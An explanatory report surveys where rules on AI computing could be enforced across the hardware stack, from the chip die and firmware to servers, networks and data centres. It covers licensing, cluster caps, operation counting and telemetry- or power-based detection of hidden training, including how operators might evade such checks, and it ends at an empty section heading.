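# Where to enforce rules on AI computing: die, firmware, software, server, enclosure, network or data centre

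## The AI compute stack and what it means to enforce a rule in it

The AI compute stack is the hardware and software that developers use to train and run AI models, from the silicon inside one chip to the building that houses tens of thousands of chips. Governments have started to regulate it. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part). The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. So far, rules on compute rely mostly on paperwork. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the American, British and European approaches all depend on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

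Another way to enforce a rule is to build it into the hardware or software, so that a forbidden computation stalls, slows down or never starts. An enforcement point is the component that can block, slow or permit a computation, and every level of the stack has candidates. A check in a software library is quick to install but nearly as quick to remove, whereas a circuit in the silicon is very hard to remove but can't be added to existing chips.

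### From the die to the data centre

The smallest unit is the die, the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel, and NVIDIA designs most of those in use. Its current Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors on two dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory close to the dies, 288 GB per GPU, hold the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its intermediate results. The chip and memory together make up an accelerator. Google's TPUs and the AI chips of AMD, Amazon and Huawei are also accelerators.

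An accelerator depends on other parts of the server. A host CPU, an ordinary general-purpose processor, sends it work. A network interface card connects it to the rest of the data centre, and a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer, monitors and manages the server. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how NVIDIA combined these parts in Blackwell, the generation before Rubin. One board carries two GPUs, a CPU and two network cards, and two such boards fill a server tray.

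Trays slide into a rack, and in the Rubin design the connectors join automatically as the tray goes in. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) reports that assembly and servicing are 18 times faster than for the previous system, in which a tray took about 100 minutes to assemble. This helps technicians, but it may also make it easier to swap a part unobserved.

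The full rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and 18 data processing units, which are network processors that take over tasks from the CPUs. A very fast scale-up network, NVLink, connects the GPUs through dedicated switches and lets them work almost as one. A slower scale-out network joins racks into a cluster. According to Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack Scale AI Architecture*, the largest configuration of NVIDIA's DGX SuperPOD links eight racks, or 576 GPUs. NVIDIA's figure for a 100-megawatt data centre is about 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or roughly 555 racks. A separate front-end network connects to storage and the internet, and a management network connects to the baseboard controllers.

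The links get slower with distance from the chip. For the H100, an older NVIDIA GPU, Petrie and Aarne give roughly 3 terabytes per second between chip and memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe, the standard connection that leads towards the cluster network. A control that inspects every byte must therefore handle about 23 times as much data per second at the memory as at the PCIe port.

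At the top of the software stack, a scheduler assigns each job to particular machines. It is part of the control plane, the management systems that allocate resources to customers and jobs. The job is usually a program written with a library such as PyTorch, which turns a model description into small GPU programs called kernels. A second library, such as NVIDIA's NCCL, manages the traffic between GPUs. On the host CPU, the driver translates kernels into machine instructions and passes them to the accelerator. The lowest layer is firmware, which runs on small processors inside the chip and elsewhere on the board. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 such processor cores in each GPU. Some of them make up the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver and can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers.

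### Measuring, deciding and acting

Discussions of "on-chip enforcement" tend to combine three jobs that can be done in different places: measuring the computation, deciding whether it is allowed, and acting on that decision. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides a chip licensing scheme into nearly the same parts, with a meter, a licence, and throttling when the licence runs out. Ansari sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. This division is similar but not identical, because verification there means proving that a claim is true, which does not settle who has the authority to allow or refuse the computation.

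Measurement can happen far from the chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits in which the cloud provider adds up each customer's computing from allocation logs and billing records. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify international agreements, lists cameras and external measurements of power draw and network traffic, which can work even on chips without security features. All of these methods produce evidence that a person or an institution must then act on, and none of them stops a computation.

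The same gap appears inside the server. Petrie and Aarne discuss software that keeps a hardware-signed record of a training run. The record is hard to falsify, but they point out that a developer can run other software that keeps no record. They propose splitting the roles: the software measures, an auditor reads the evidence and decides, and the accelerator's firmware enforces the decision by requiring a new permit periodically for the accelerator to keep working (offline licensing).

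This section uses the example of a rule that no operator may link more than 576 accelerators without approval. Such a cap appeals to regulators because training the most capable models currently requires many accelerators exchanging data at high speed.

Petrie and Aarne describe a protocol that could enforce the cap on cluster size. It relies on a guarantee processor, a small auditable processor that monitors an accelerator and checks its use against rules. The operator first declares which devices will send data to which. The guarantee processor at each accelerator reads this plan, lists the receiving devices and sends a request to an outside governance service. If the cluster is within the cap, the service returns a certificate and the public keys of the approved devices. (A public key lets anyone encrypt a message that only the holder of the matching private key can read.) Each guarantee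 processor then generates a session key, a fresh secret that encrypts its outgoing traffic, and sends it only to those devices. Someone could still plug a 577th GPU into the same switch, but that GPU could not decrypt the data it receives.

Other versions of the cap put the roles elsewhere. The fixed set and the adjustable cap in the table come from O'Gara and colleagues.

| Version of the cap | What measures | Who decides | What acts |
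|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud scheduler | Allocation records in the control plane | The cloud provider, following the law or its own terms | The scheduler, which assigns no further machines |
| Fixed set | Chips, which test for unlisted partners and altered firmware | Whoever approved the list, once, at assembly | Chips, which shut down after an unauthorised change |
| Adjustable cap | Each chip, by checking its partners' cryptographic identities | A regulator or other trusted body, which can change the number | The chip, which limits or stops its traffic |
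| Encrypted links | The guarantee processor, from the declared plan | An outside approval service | The encryption hardware, which needs the right keys |

Enforcing the rule in the scheduler is by far the cheapest option, and it may be enough if the cloud provider is honest. But it binds only customers, because the provider controls the scheduler. O'Gara and colleagues point out that management programs have the most information about a cluster, but that it is unclear whether anyone can make them enforce a limit without creating easy ways round it. Components that are harder to alter have less information. A host CPU has information about its own server's connections, and a network card or switch receives information only about its direct neighbours.

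Caps also have a weakness that isn't specific to any one component. An operator could divide a training run between two supposedly separate clusters and use a few compromised devices to pass results between them. This might require tampering with only a handful of chips, whereas evading a rule that applies to each chip separately, such as a licence, would require tampering with every chip.

### Where one layer ends and the next begins

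Firmware and drivers are both code, and the important difference is who can replace them. A server's owner can modify or replace the driver, since it runs on a computer the owner controls. Firmware on a modern accelerator usually runs only if the accelerator's maker has signed it. Code that the driver loads onto the chip at start-up counts as firmware for enforcement purposes if the chip checks the maker's signature before running it, wherever the file is stored.

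The line between the die and the firmware that runs on it is subtler, because both sit in the same silicon. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks spread through the accelerator's circuits, each able to keep the surrounding logic from working without authorisation. These blocks are a control on the die because their logic is fixed at manufacture, and neither owner nor maker can rewrite it later. A licence check in firmware also runs inside the chip, so its signals are about as hard for an attacker to reach, but whoever holds the signing key can replace or remove the check. Updates also let the maker repair mistakes in firmware, whereas a mistake in a circuit stays until the next generation of chips.

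Five security terms recur in nearly all of these designs, and they build on each other. The root of trust is the component, usually one that holds a secret key, that must be trustworthy for the other checks to work. No lower layer checks it, so trusting it means trusting the company that designed it and put the key there.

Secure boot is a start-up check that lets a device run only code signed by an approved party. The signer uses a private key, and the device holds the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot create one. Secure boot alone would still accept an old version with a known flaw, because its signature remains valid. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a version number in protected memory and accepting only firmware with a higher one. Petrie and Aarne add that secure boot makes firmware harder to subvert than ordinary software but does not protect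 it fully against physical attack.

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the code it is running. The device computes a digital fingerprint of the code, signs it with a private key meant never to leave the chip, and sends it to a verifier, who checks the signature against a public key registered beforehand. The verifier normally includes a fresh random number in the request so that nobody can reuse an old statement. The result establishes which code started on which chip, but not whether that code has flaws, and it cannot be trusted if somebody has copied the private key.

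A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area in which code runs shielded from the machine's operator. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing, so that customers can process data the provider cannot read. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne described NVIDIA's version as an early release limited to a single server. By 2026 the company was advertising it for the Vera Rubin rack, according to the CRN Asia headline *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server*. Shielding a larger area does not necessarily make the protection stronger. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) argues that current environments assume that the manufacturer is honest and that people with physical access to the machine will not attack it.

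### Who might break the rule

That second assumption is reasonable for a bank renting servers, but it may fail completely for a rule on computing, because the party with physical access is often the party the rule binds. Unlike an outsider, an operator who owns the machine does not have to get past the fence, the guards and the network defences, and has the tools, the maintenance records and as much time as needed. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get round a mechanism, including an otherwise respectable company evading a regulation. CNAS warns that commercial security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand.

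CNAS sorts the settings by how much attackers will spend and whether they mind being discovered. In a minimally adversarial setting, they spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend heavily but still need to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and do not mind being discovered.

Having to hide limits how much a cheater can do. A company cheating a domestic regulator has to involve few people because of the risk of whistleblowers, and it can explain away only so many "lost" devices at an inspection. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud, one of the larger known cases, which involved dozens of employees. They think a state secretly cheating on a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, and a state that has openly left the treaty might use thousands, working out a method once and then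 applying it to all its accelerators.

Tamper-evident protection, which shows an inspector that someone has opened a barrier, can be enough against a party that cheats in secret. Ansari argues that this is the right standard for governing AI hardware in general, by analogy with the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The argument holds as long as the inspected party wants to stay in the agreement. Once a state has decided to leave, other governments learn nothing new from a broken seal. Petrie and Aarne conclude that guarantees about future use need a tamper-responsive barrier, which disables the accelerator before an attacker can reach the control. Sealed enclosures could provide such a barrier.

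The attacker's aim also matters. Someone trying to steal a model's weights may need to compromise only one device. An operator trying to escape a licensing rule on a useful scale may have to modify thousands of accelerators or more, so the key figure is the cost of modifying each one.

### Five yardsticks

Tamper resistance is how much effort and money an attacker needs to defeat a control, both to find a method and to repeat it on each device. A software flaw often takes a lot of work to find but almost none to exploit again, while a physical attack usually has to be done from the start on every chip. O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the resources to break, and "tamper-resistant" for protection that some attackers have the resources to break and others don't. Most real equipment is tamper-resistant in this sense.

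Updatability is the ability to change the rule or repair the control after the hardware has shipped. Fixed rules become outdated quickly in this field. Ansari notes that the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is fixed, while the computing used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months.

Retrofit means adding a control to hardware already made or installed. Without it, a control takes effect only as new chips replace old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to put a new feature into all leading accelerator designs, and a further 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation stops being useful for the most advanced work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts in earnest.

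Performance cost covers lost speed, extra power, extra money and downtime. The same authors' rough guess is that developers would ordinarily accept a 1 to 2 percent rise in cost, 5 percent if regulation demands it, and 20 percent with strong backing from top leadership.

The last criterion is who controls the layer, because a regulator needs the cooperation of whoever designs it, holds its signing keys or can replace it. Usually only the maker can issue new firmware for its chip. A network card is easier to replace, and Amazon has put its own cards into its version of NVIDIA's racks.

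No single layer does well on all five, because improving one tends to worsen another. The 2025 reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a proposal to pair accelerators with guarantee processors inside secure enclosures, compare integrated hardware, retrofitted hardware, firmware and software. Integrated hardware is the most secure but takes the longest to become available. Retrofitted hardware is available sooner but is easier to detach from the accelerator. Firmware and software are the quickest, but their security depends on the protections the existing chip already has.

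Security conflicts with performance in a similar way. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3 percent of its computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic about 11 percent, so protection takes more computing power the closer it is to the die. Security also conflicts with repairs. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 H100s, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta traced 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to hardware faults. An operator with that failure rate needs to open machines and replace parts, which a strong seal prevents.

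Updates raise the hardest conflict, because the channel a regulator uses to tighten a rule could also be used to loosen it or to shut down another country's chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the overview report in the flexHEG series, leaves open whether the chip's owner alone, a quorum of states, or something in between should hold this power. It also suggests that guarantee processors could block a chip that has not installed an update for, say, three months. Flaws would then get repaired everywhere, but every operator would depend on whoever signs the updates for a new one every three months.

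## What can be measured at each layer

A control can only act on what it can measure, and different rules need different measurements. A training threshold needs a count of operations. A cap on cluster size needs the identity of each device and a record of which devices exchange data. A licence that covers only inference (running a finished model) needs some sign of what the chips are doing, such as the instructions they receive, the contents of their memory, or an indirect clue like power draw. Export rules need a chip's location, and sanctions need the customer's name.

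### Which readings exist where

The table lists these quantities by layer and rates how easily an operator who owns the machines could falsify each reading. "Easy" means the operator need only change ordinary software. "Medium" means they must alter firmware or hardware, or keep false readings from several components consistent. "Hard" means they must attack the chip itself or an instrument that the verifier owns. The ratings are rough judgements based on what Petrie and Aarne report about each component.

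| Quantity | Die and firmware | Driver and libraries | Server board and network card | Switches | Control plane | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations performed | Own chip: hard | Own server: easy | Estimate only: medium | – | Chip-hours only: easy | Loose ceiling from power: hard |
| Memory contents | Own chip: hard | Own server: easy | Direct reads: medium | – | – | – |
| Instructions | Own chip: hard | Own server: easy | If they pass through the card: medium | – | Submitted program: easy | – |
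| Traffic between chips | Own links: hard | Own server: easy | Own server: medium | All that passes through: medium | Planned layout: easy | Only what enters or leaves: hard |
| Power draw | Own chip: hard | Own server: easy | Own server: medium | – | Reported totals: easy | Whole site: hard |
| Device identity | Secret key: hard | Reported name: easy | Component identity: medium | Neighbours: medium | Inventory: easy | Serial numbers: medium |
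| Location | Only by timing replies: medium | – | – | – | Stated address: easy | Direct inspection: hard |
| Customer identity | – | – | – | – | Account records: medium | Contracts: medium |

The die column is optimistic because it assumes that the chip signs its readings with a key the operator can't reach. Today, software that the operator controls reports the counter readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that the operator could invent the values, or replay old ones from a permitted job while a hidden one runs. Without signatures, most of the "hard" entries in that column become "easy".

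Readings taken on the board can be falsified. A network card can read an accelerator's memory directly, but the data passes through several components, any of which a sophisticated operator might alter. The management module on a server board has power readings, but it sits off the main data path, which makes its readings easier to fake. A sealed enclosure has no column because it shows only whether somebody has opened it, though it can make every reading taken inside it harder to falsify.

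### A threshold that no single chip reaches

Suppose a rule applies to training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. One chip would need nearly 8,000 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and would reach it in 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days.

By then each chip has performed 10²² operations, one ten-thousandth of the threshold. A chip that spent the same 289 days answering chatbot queries at the same rate would have the same count. A lower limit per chip doesn't help, because the developer can spread the work across more chips. With 40,000 chips, the work would take 72 days and each chip would perform only 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. So the count has to cover every chip that contributed to the model and no others.

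The easiest way to get such a count is to multiply chips by hours and ask the developer what the chips were used for. Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to cheat. A developer with its own data centre could claim that 80 percent of its computing goes to inference when all of it goes to one training run. Or it could present the successive stages of a single run as several unrelated projects.

### Counting operations across many chips

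Their alternative attaches the count to the data. It relies on an interlock, a component on the accelerator's data path, and assumes the interlock has a correct count of its own accelerator's operations. That count might come from hardware counters, the kernels the accelerator executes, or an estimate based on power use.

1. The operator switches every accelerator off long enough to empty its memory, so that no earlier results survive, and switches it on again.
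2. Each interlock generates a new random session identifier and sets the count for that session to zero. The count rises as the accelerator works.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock puts its whole log in front of the data. The log has one line for each session whose work could have influenced the data, with that session's count.
4. The receiving interlock compares the incoming log with its own. It adds any session that is new to it, and where both logs list the same session it keeps the higher count.
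5. The sum of all the lines is the number of operations that could have contributed to the data now on that accelerator.

The separate lines prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B's count would be 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000. A would then add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. With separate lines, A's log lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

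In the 289-day run, each log would end up with 10,000 lines of about 10²² operations each, totalling roughly 10²⁶. Each line needs 16 bytes for an identifier and 12 for a count, so the log would be about 280 kilobytes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million sources would be roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

A log sent ahead of a long data stream could be out of date by the time the stream ends, because the accelerator keeps computing. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for operations during the transfer and halts the stream if the accelerator exceeds it. The error this introduces doesn't grow with each report, because the receiver keeps the highest value reported instead of adding the reports together.

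Data from outside the cluster is a bigger problem. A developer could stop a run just below the limit, save the weights, and load them into a new run as though they were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest two defences. The first is for the interlock to record a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of everything that enters, so that an auditor can later confirm that the data with that hash was, for instance, written by people. The second is to accept outside data only after a delay. They calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ by repeated restarts. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to meaningfully slow clusters that try to combine their work in parallel. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter freely, provided the log keeps a running total of them.

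The scheme counts all computing that could have influenced a result, which isn't quite what a law on training compute would regulate. A single exchange of data between two unrelated jobs would add each job's total to the other's. The scheme can also undercount, because it leaves out work whose results an accelerator never sent, such as failed attempts at writing synthetic reasoning examples. The totals also depend on each accelerator's local count, so an interlock that under-reports its own accelerator's work, or omits entries from its log, corrupts the totals of accelerators downstream.

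### Inferring the work from the chip's own counters

Often a verifier only wants to know whether a chip is training a model. Researchers have had classifiers for this for years. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a report on the regulatory role of cloud providers, cites a 2022 classifier that distinguished ten model architectures with 95 percent accuracy. The users whose workloads it classified had no reason to disguise them, but an operator subject to a rule might.

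Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested disguises systematically. They recorded nine standard readings that NVIDIA's management software reports once a second, including power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. The recordings cover 162 workloads on nine GPU models and total about 117 GPU-hours. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguises and retrained the classifier after each round.

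Across the whole collection, the classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy and a false-positive rate of about 3 percent. If a monitor judged every chip separately, a site with 40,000 GPUs running only inference would have around 1,200 of them wrongly flagged at any moment. A regulator would have to pool readings across many chips or over longer periods.

The classifier was less reliable when the work was disguised. An evader with a copy of it escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining on other disguises, the classifier caught 43 to 87 percent of work using disguises that were not in its training data. The 43 percent figure is for disguised low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to a model and leaves most of its weights unchanged. Nobody would train a 10²⁶-operation model from scratch that way. When several GPUs trained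 together, on servers with up to eight, the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of the disguised work, and large training runs are much more like this case.

All of this assumes that the counter readings haven't been falsified. To protect them, Rahman and Tajdari call for a tamper-resistant path for reading the values, signatures on the data in transit, and secure boot for the monitoring software. Collecting more detailed counters can also be slow. Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE, a 2026 system that reads 24 performance counters for each kernel, identified types of inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy but added 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time.

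### Measuring power from outside

A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's software by using its own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 and took 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power when the chip updated the weights.

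They then recorded training under four disguises and tested a classifier on each one after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, diluted LoRA, which mixes small updates into a stream of inference, it caught 48 to 88 percent. Adding a rule that looks for the power dip raised detection to at least 98 percent. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

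These figures may not carry over to other workloads, even on the same type of chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. The version trained on disguised workloads caught all three runs in which training shared the GPU with inference, but it also labelled every sample of genuine prompt processing as training. The version not trained on disguised workloads mislabelled only 2.4 percent of the prompt processing but missed one of the three runs completely.

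In Kimpson's own method, the operator declares its permitted work, the verifier records the current while the GPU does that work, and a model flags anything that looks different. This requires no examples of cheating. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the samples of hidden training. Run as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 training episodes hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

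The monitor's weakness is its reference recording. In one test, adding about a minute and a half of training to a recording of nearly half an hour hid one kind of covert run completely, and the monitor gave no sign that anything was wrong. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and test the monitor now and then with known training. An alarm means only that the work differs from the declaration. The experiment used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, and a company that serves many models would have far more work to declare and record.

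Power is much worse at showing how many operations ran. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss. The energy of an operation depends on the number format and on the values being multiplied, and the operator chooses both. Write *h* for the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up. The declared operations cost between *r*_low and *r*_high joules each, hidden ones cost at least *r*_hidden, and *b* is the slack from uncertain overheads such as cooling. The hidden work, as a share of the machine's capacity, is then at most

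β = the smaller of *h*(*r*_high − *r*_low)/*r*_hidden + *b* and (1 − *h*)γ.

The first expression is the energy an operator can free by running the declared work on as little energy as possible. The second is the machine time left over, where γ is the speed of hidden operations relative to declared ones. On an NVIDIA A100, declared 16-bit operations use 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules each, and hidden 8-bit operations use at least 0.51. The overhead term *b* is about 0.26 and γ is 2. The worst case is *h* = 0.42, where both expressions equal about 1.16.

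So the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the machine could do in the declared format. This is an upper bound that a real operator may not reach, but a schedule the team constructed did hide 41 percent. If the verifier can re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions, the bound falls to 5.9 percent. A power meter is therefore most useful for operation counts when the operator also has to declare its work in detail.

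### The view from the facility meter

A meter further from the chip can be better at recognising training. In a large run, thousands of chips alternate in step between computing and exchanging results, about once a second, and their power draw falls by about 30 percent during each exchange. On a single A100, the same rhythm changes the power draw by only about 0.4 percent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) quotes Meta's account of training Llama 3.1, in which the data centre's power consumption jumped by tens of megawatts at once.

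Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. On simulated five-minute recordings, it caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

Of the eight disguises tested, only large variations in the amount of work per training step did much to hide training. Under the strongest version, 13 percent of runs were still undetected after a day, and nearly all of those would have stayed hidden however long the detector ran. In a small-scale test, the disguise increased the computing needed for training by 93 percent. If that held for the 10²⁶-operation example, which nobody has checked, the run would take about 560 days instead of 289.

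The results are weaker than the percentages suggest because the recordings came from a model of a data centre, not a real one. Batteries between the chips and the meter could flatten the rhythm, and some data centres may install them anyway to protect the grid. Large batches of inference can have a rhythm like training, so an honest operator could trigger the detector.

### Clues in network traffic

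Training and inference also use the network differently. Chips that train copies of a model have to share their updates, whereas chips that process separate batches of inference requests need to exchange little data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that this difference could be hard to fake if the limits are well designed, but that advances in distributed training may change that. But *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern inference, argues that algorithms which need little communication can already make each machine's use of computing and bandwidth look like non-AI work.

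A verifier could also record the traffic itself instead of inferring the work from traffic patterns. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes tamper-evident taps that log random samples of the data and kernels going into and out of the accelerators, for comparison with the code the operator declared. It describes taps between servers as more practical than taps between chips, since the links between servers are much slower. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts the tap at the edge of the data centre and stores only hashes, which protects customers' text. Such a tap covers everything that enters or leaves the data centre, but not the exchanges between chips during training.

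### Is closer better?

For the arithmetic itself, evidence mostly gets better the closer the instrument is to the computation. Only an instrument on or near the chip can read the instructions and memory, and a power meter is a poor substitute for an operation counter. But a trustworthy reading also has to reach the verifier without passing through the operator's hands, so a clamp meter that the verifier owns, outside the server, may give better evidence than an unsigned counter on the die.

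Detailed records are also large and hard to interpret. Petrie and Aarne guess that describing every kernel would produce about 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator. For 10,000 accelerators over 289 days, that is about 2.5 petabytes, and an auditor would still have to work out which multiplications belonged to which model.

Purpose and ownership aren't visible on the chip. Suppose two companies, secretly working together, each rent 5,000 chips from a different cloud provider for the 289 days, and each uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold. The chips' counters would be accurate and would show nothing wrong. If the two computations exchanged results, the combined logs of the flexHEG scheme would show the total, but not who was behind it. Account records might connect the two companies, but only if the companies had named their real owners and somebody compared both providers'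 records.

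## Controls built into the silicon die

A control belongs to the die if nobody can rewrite it after the chip leaves the factory. It may be a circuit, a row of fuses that can each be set only once, or start-up code in read-only memory. The read-only code that verifies the firmware's signature at power-on is therefore part of the die, but the firmware is not, because the maker can update it.

Very few on-die controls for governing AI exist yet. Ansari calls enforcement embedded in hardware largely theoretical, and the evidence comes mostly from designs, simulations and experience with other kinds of chip.

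### Limits, fuses and a processor on the die

The simplest control is a slower chip. A designer can leave out computing units or, as with some chips made for export, give the chip slower links to other chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) classes the American export rules as a static control of this type because they cap the total processing performance of chips sold to certain regions. Such a limit affects every use of the chip. If it halved each chip's speed, the 289-day training run on 10,000 chips would need about 20,000 chips to finish in the same time, and a hospital with a single chip would also lose half its speed. The limit makes a large run more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

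Ma and Forzani would prefer an adjustable limit. They simulated small circuits that restrict an NVIDIA A100's use of its own on-chip memory while it runs. The circuits need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), a negligible addition to a chip with tens of billions of transistors. After the limit is changed, the chip settles at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond at 1 GHz. Although the circuits are permanent, the limit can be changed, for example by a signed command from a trusted authority.

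Fuses are less flexible because each one stores a bit that can change only once. An electronic fuse is a thin conductor that a strong current permanently breaks, and an antifuse is a gap that a high voltage permanently closes. Chipmakers use them to switch off faulty cores, to give each chip its own identity, and to store the key against which start-up code checks signatures. A rule based on fuses can be tightened over time but never relaxed. For example, a designer could include eight fuses that each take an eighth off the chip's top speed, and a regulator could order them burned one by one, but the speed lost to a fuse burned by mistake could not be restored.

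The guarantee processor can also sit on the accelerator's own die. Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing blocks on a Blackwell GPU, which would take about 0.5 percent of the GPU's computing power. The processor and its wiring are permanent, but the rules it checks arrive later as signed code, so it is partly a die-level control and partly firmware. To reassure people who distrust the maker, Petrie and Aarne suggest installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and having them vote. This requires separate chips, because a single die comes from one factory.

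### Ten thousand off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, by James Petrie, who also co-wrote the flexHEG reports, proposes building thousands of security blocks into a chip. Each block is a dead man's switch, which stops unless it keeps receiving permission, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

1. When the chip powers on, each block's usage allowance is zero.
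2. The block generates a random number, and the chip passes it to whoever authorises use, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation the block carries out reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops.

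Each block does a simple job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or steering data packets left or right. If a block stops, the chip's results are wrong, so an attacker has to defeat every block, or at least most of them (Petrie says both).

The random number keeps anyone from using a licence twice. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips, and two licences per block per day, the scheme would use about 3.7 × 10¹³ licences in five years. The chance that a new 128-bit number matches an old one would then be about 10⁻²⁵. But the authoriser would have to sign about 230,000 licences a second. Longer licences would reduce that load but would let a stolen chip keep working for longer.

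Petrie also proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip, in case one has a flaw. One variant replaces the random number with a counter made of antifuses, and daily licences over five years would use about 2,000 antifuses. Another needs no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence must contain 50 that the block picks at random. After about 100 licences, an attacker could know half the secret and would have to guess about 25 bits to forge the next licence. Trying every combination at one guess per second would take about a year.

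### Area, power and the price of an attack

A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie puts the whole block at roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would have 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. This estimate is based on a transistor count rather than a finished layout, and it leaves out the wiring that would carry licences to 10,000 places on the chip. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher sceptical of hardware governance, objects that such features take up space that could hold more computing cores. If the estimate is roughly right, the loss is well within the 1 to 2 percent that Petrie and Aarne think developers would ordinarily accept.

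Petrie gives no figure for power consumption. The signature circuits would run only when a licence arrives, so they should use little power on average. The counters would run whenever the chip did, and a designer would have to measure their power use.

The paper also gives no price for an attack, but its assumptions imply a break-even point. The main adversary is a secret project with $1 billion, and the aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. That gives the attacker $100,000 per chip, or $10 per block if all 10,000 blocks on each chip must be disabled. The design would therefore withstand this attack if disabling a block cost much more than $10, including the cost of ruined chips. Petrie thinks physical changes on this scale would be extremely complex, because most common circuit-editing tools are too coarse for the newest chips and the security transistors would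 sit right beside the ones they guard. These obstacles would not protect against a flaw in the logic itself, which an attacker could exploit on every block at once.

Requiring all the blocks to agree also makes a chip more likely to fail. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would lose at least one. Chipmakers often include spare units, which might make up for some of these failures.

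### Is the die really harder to get round?

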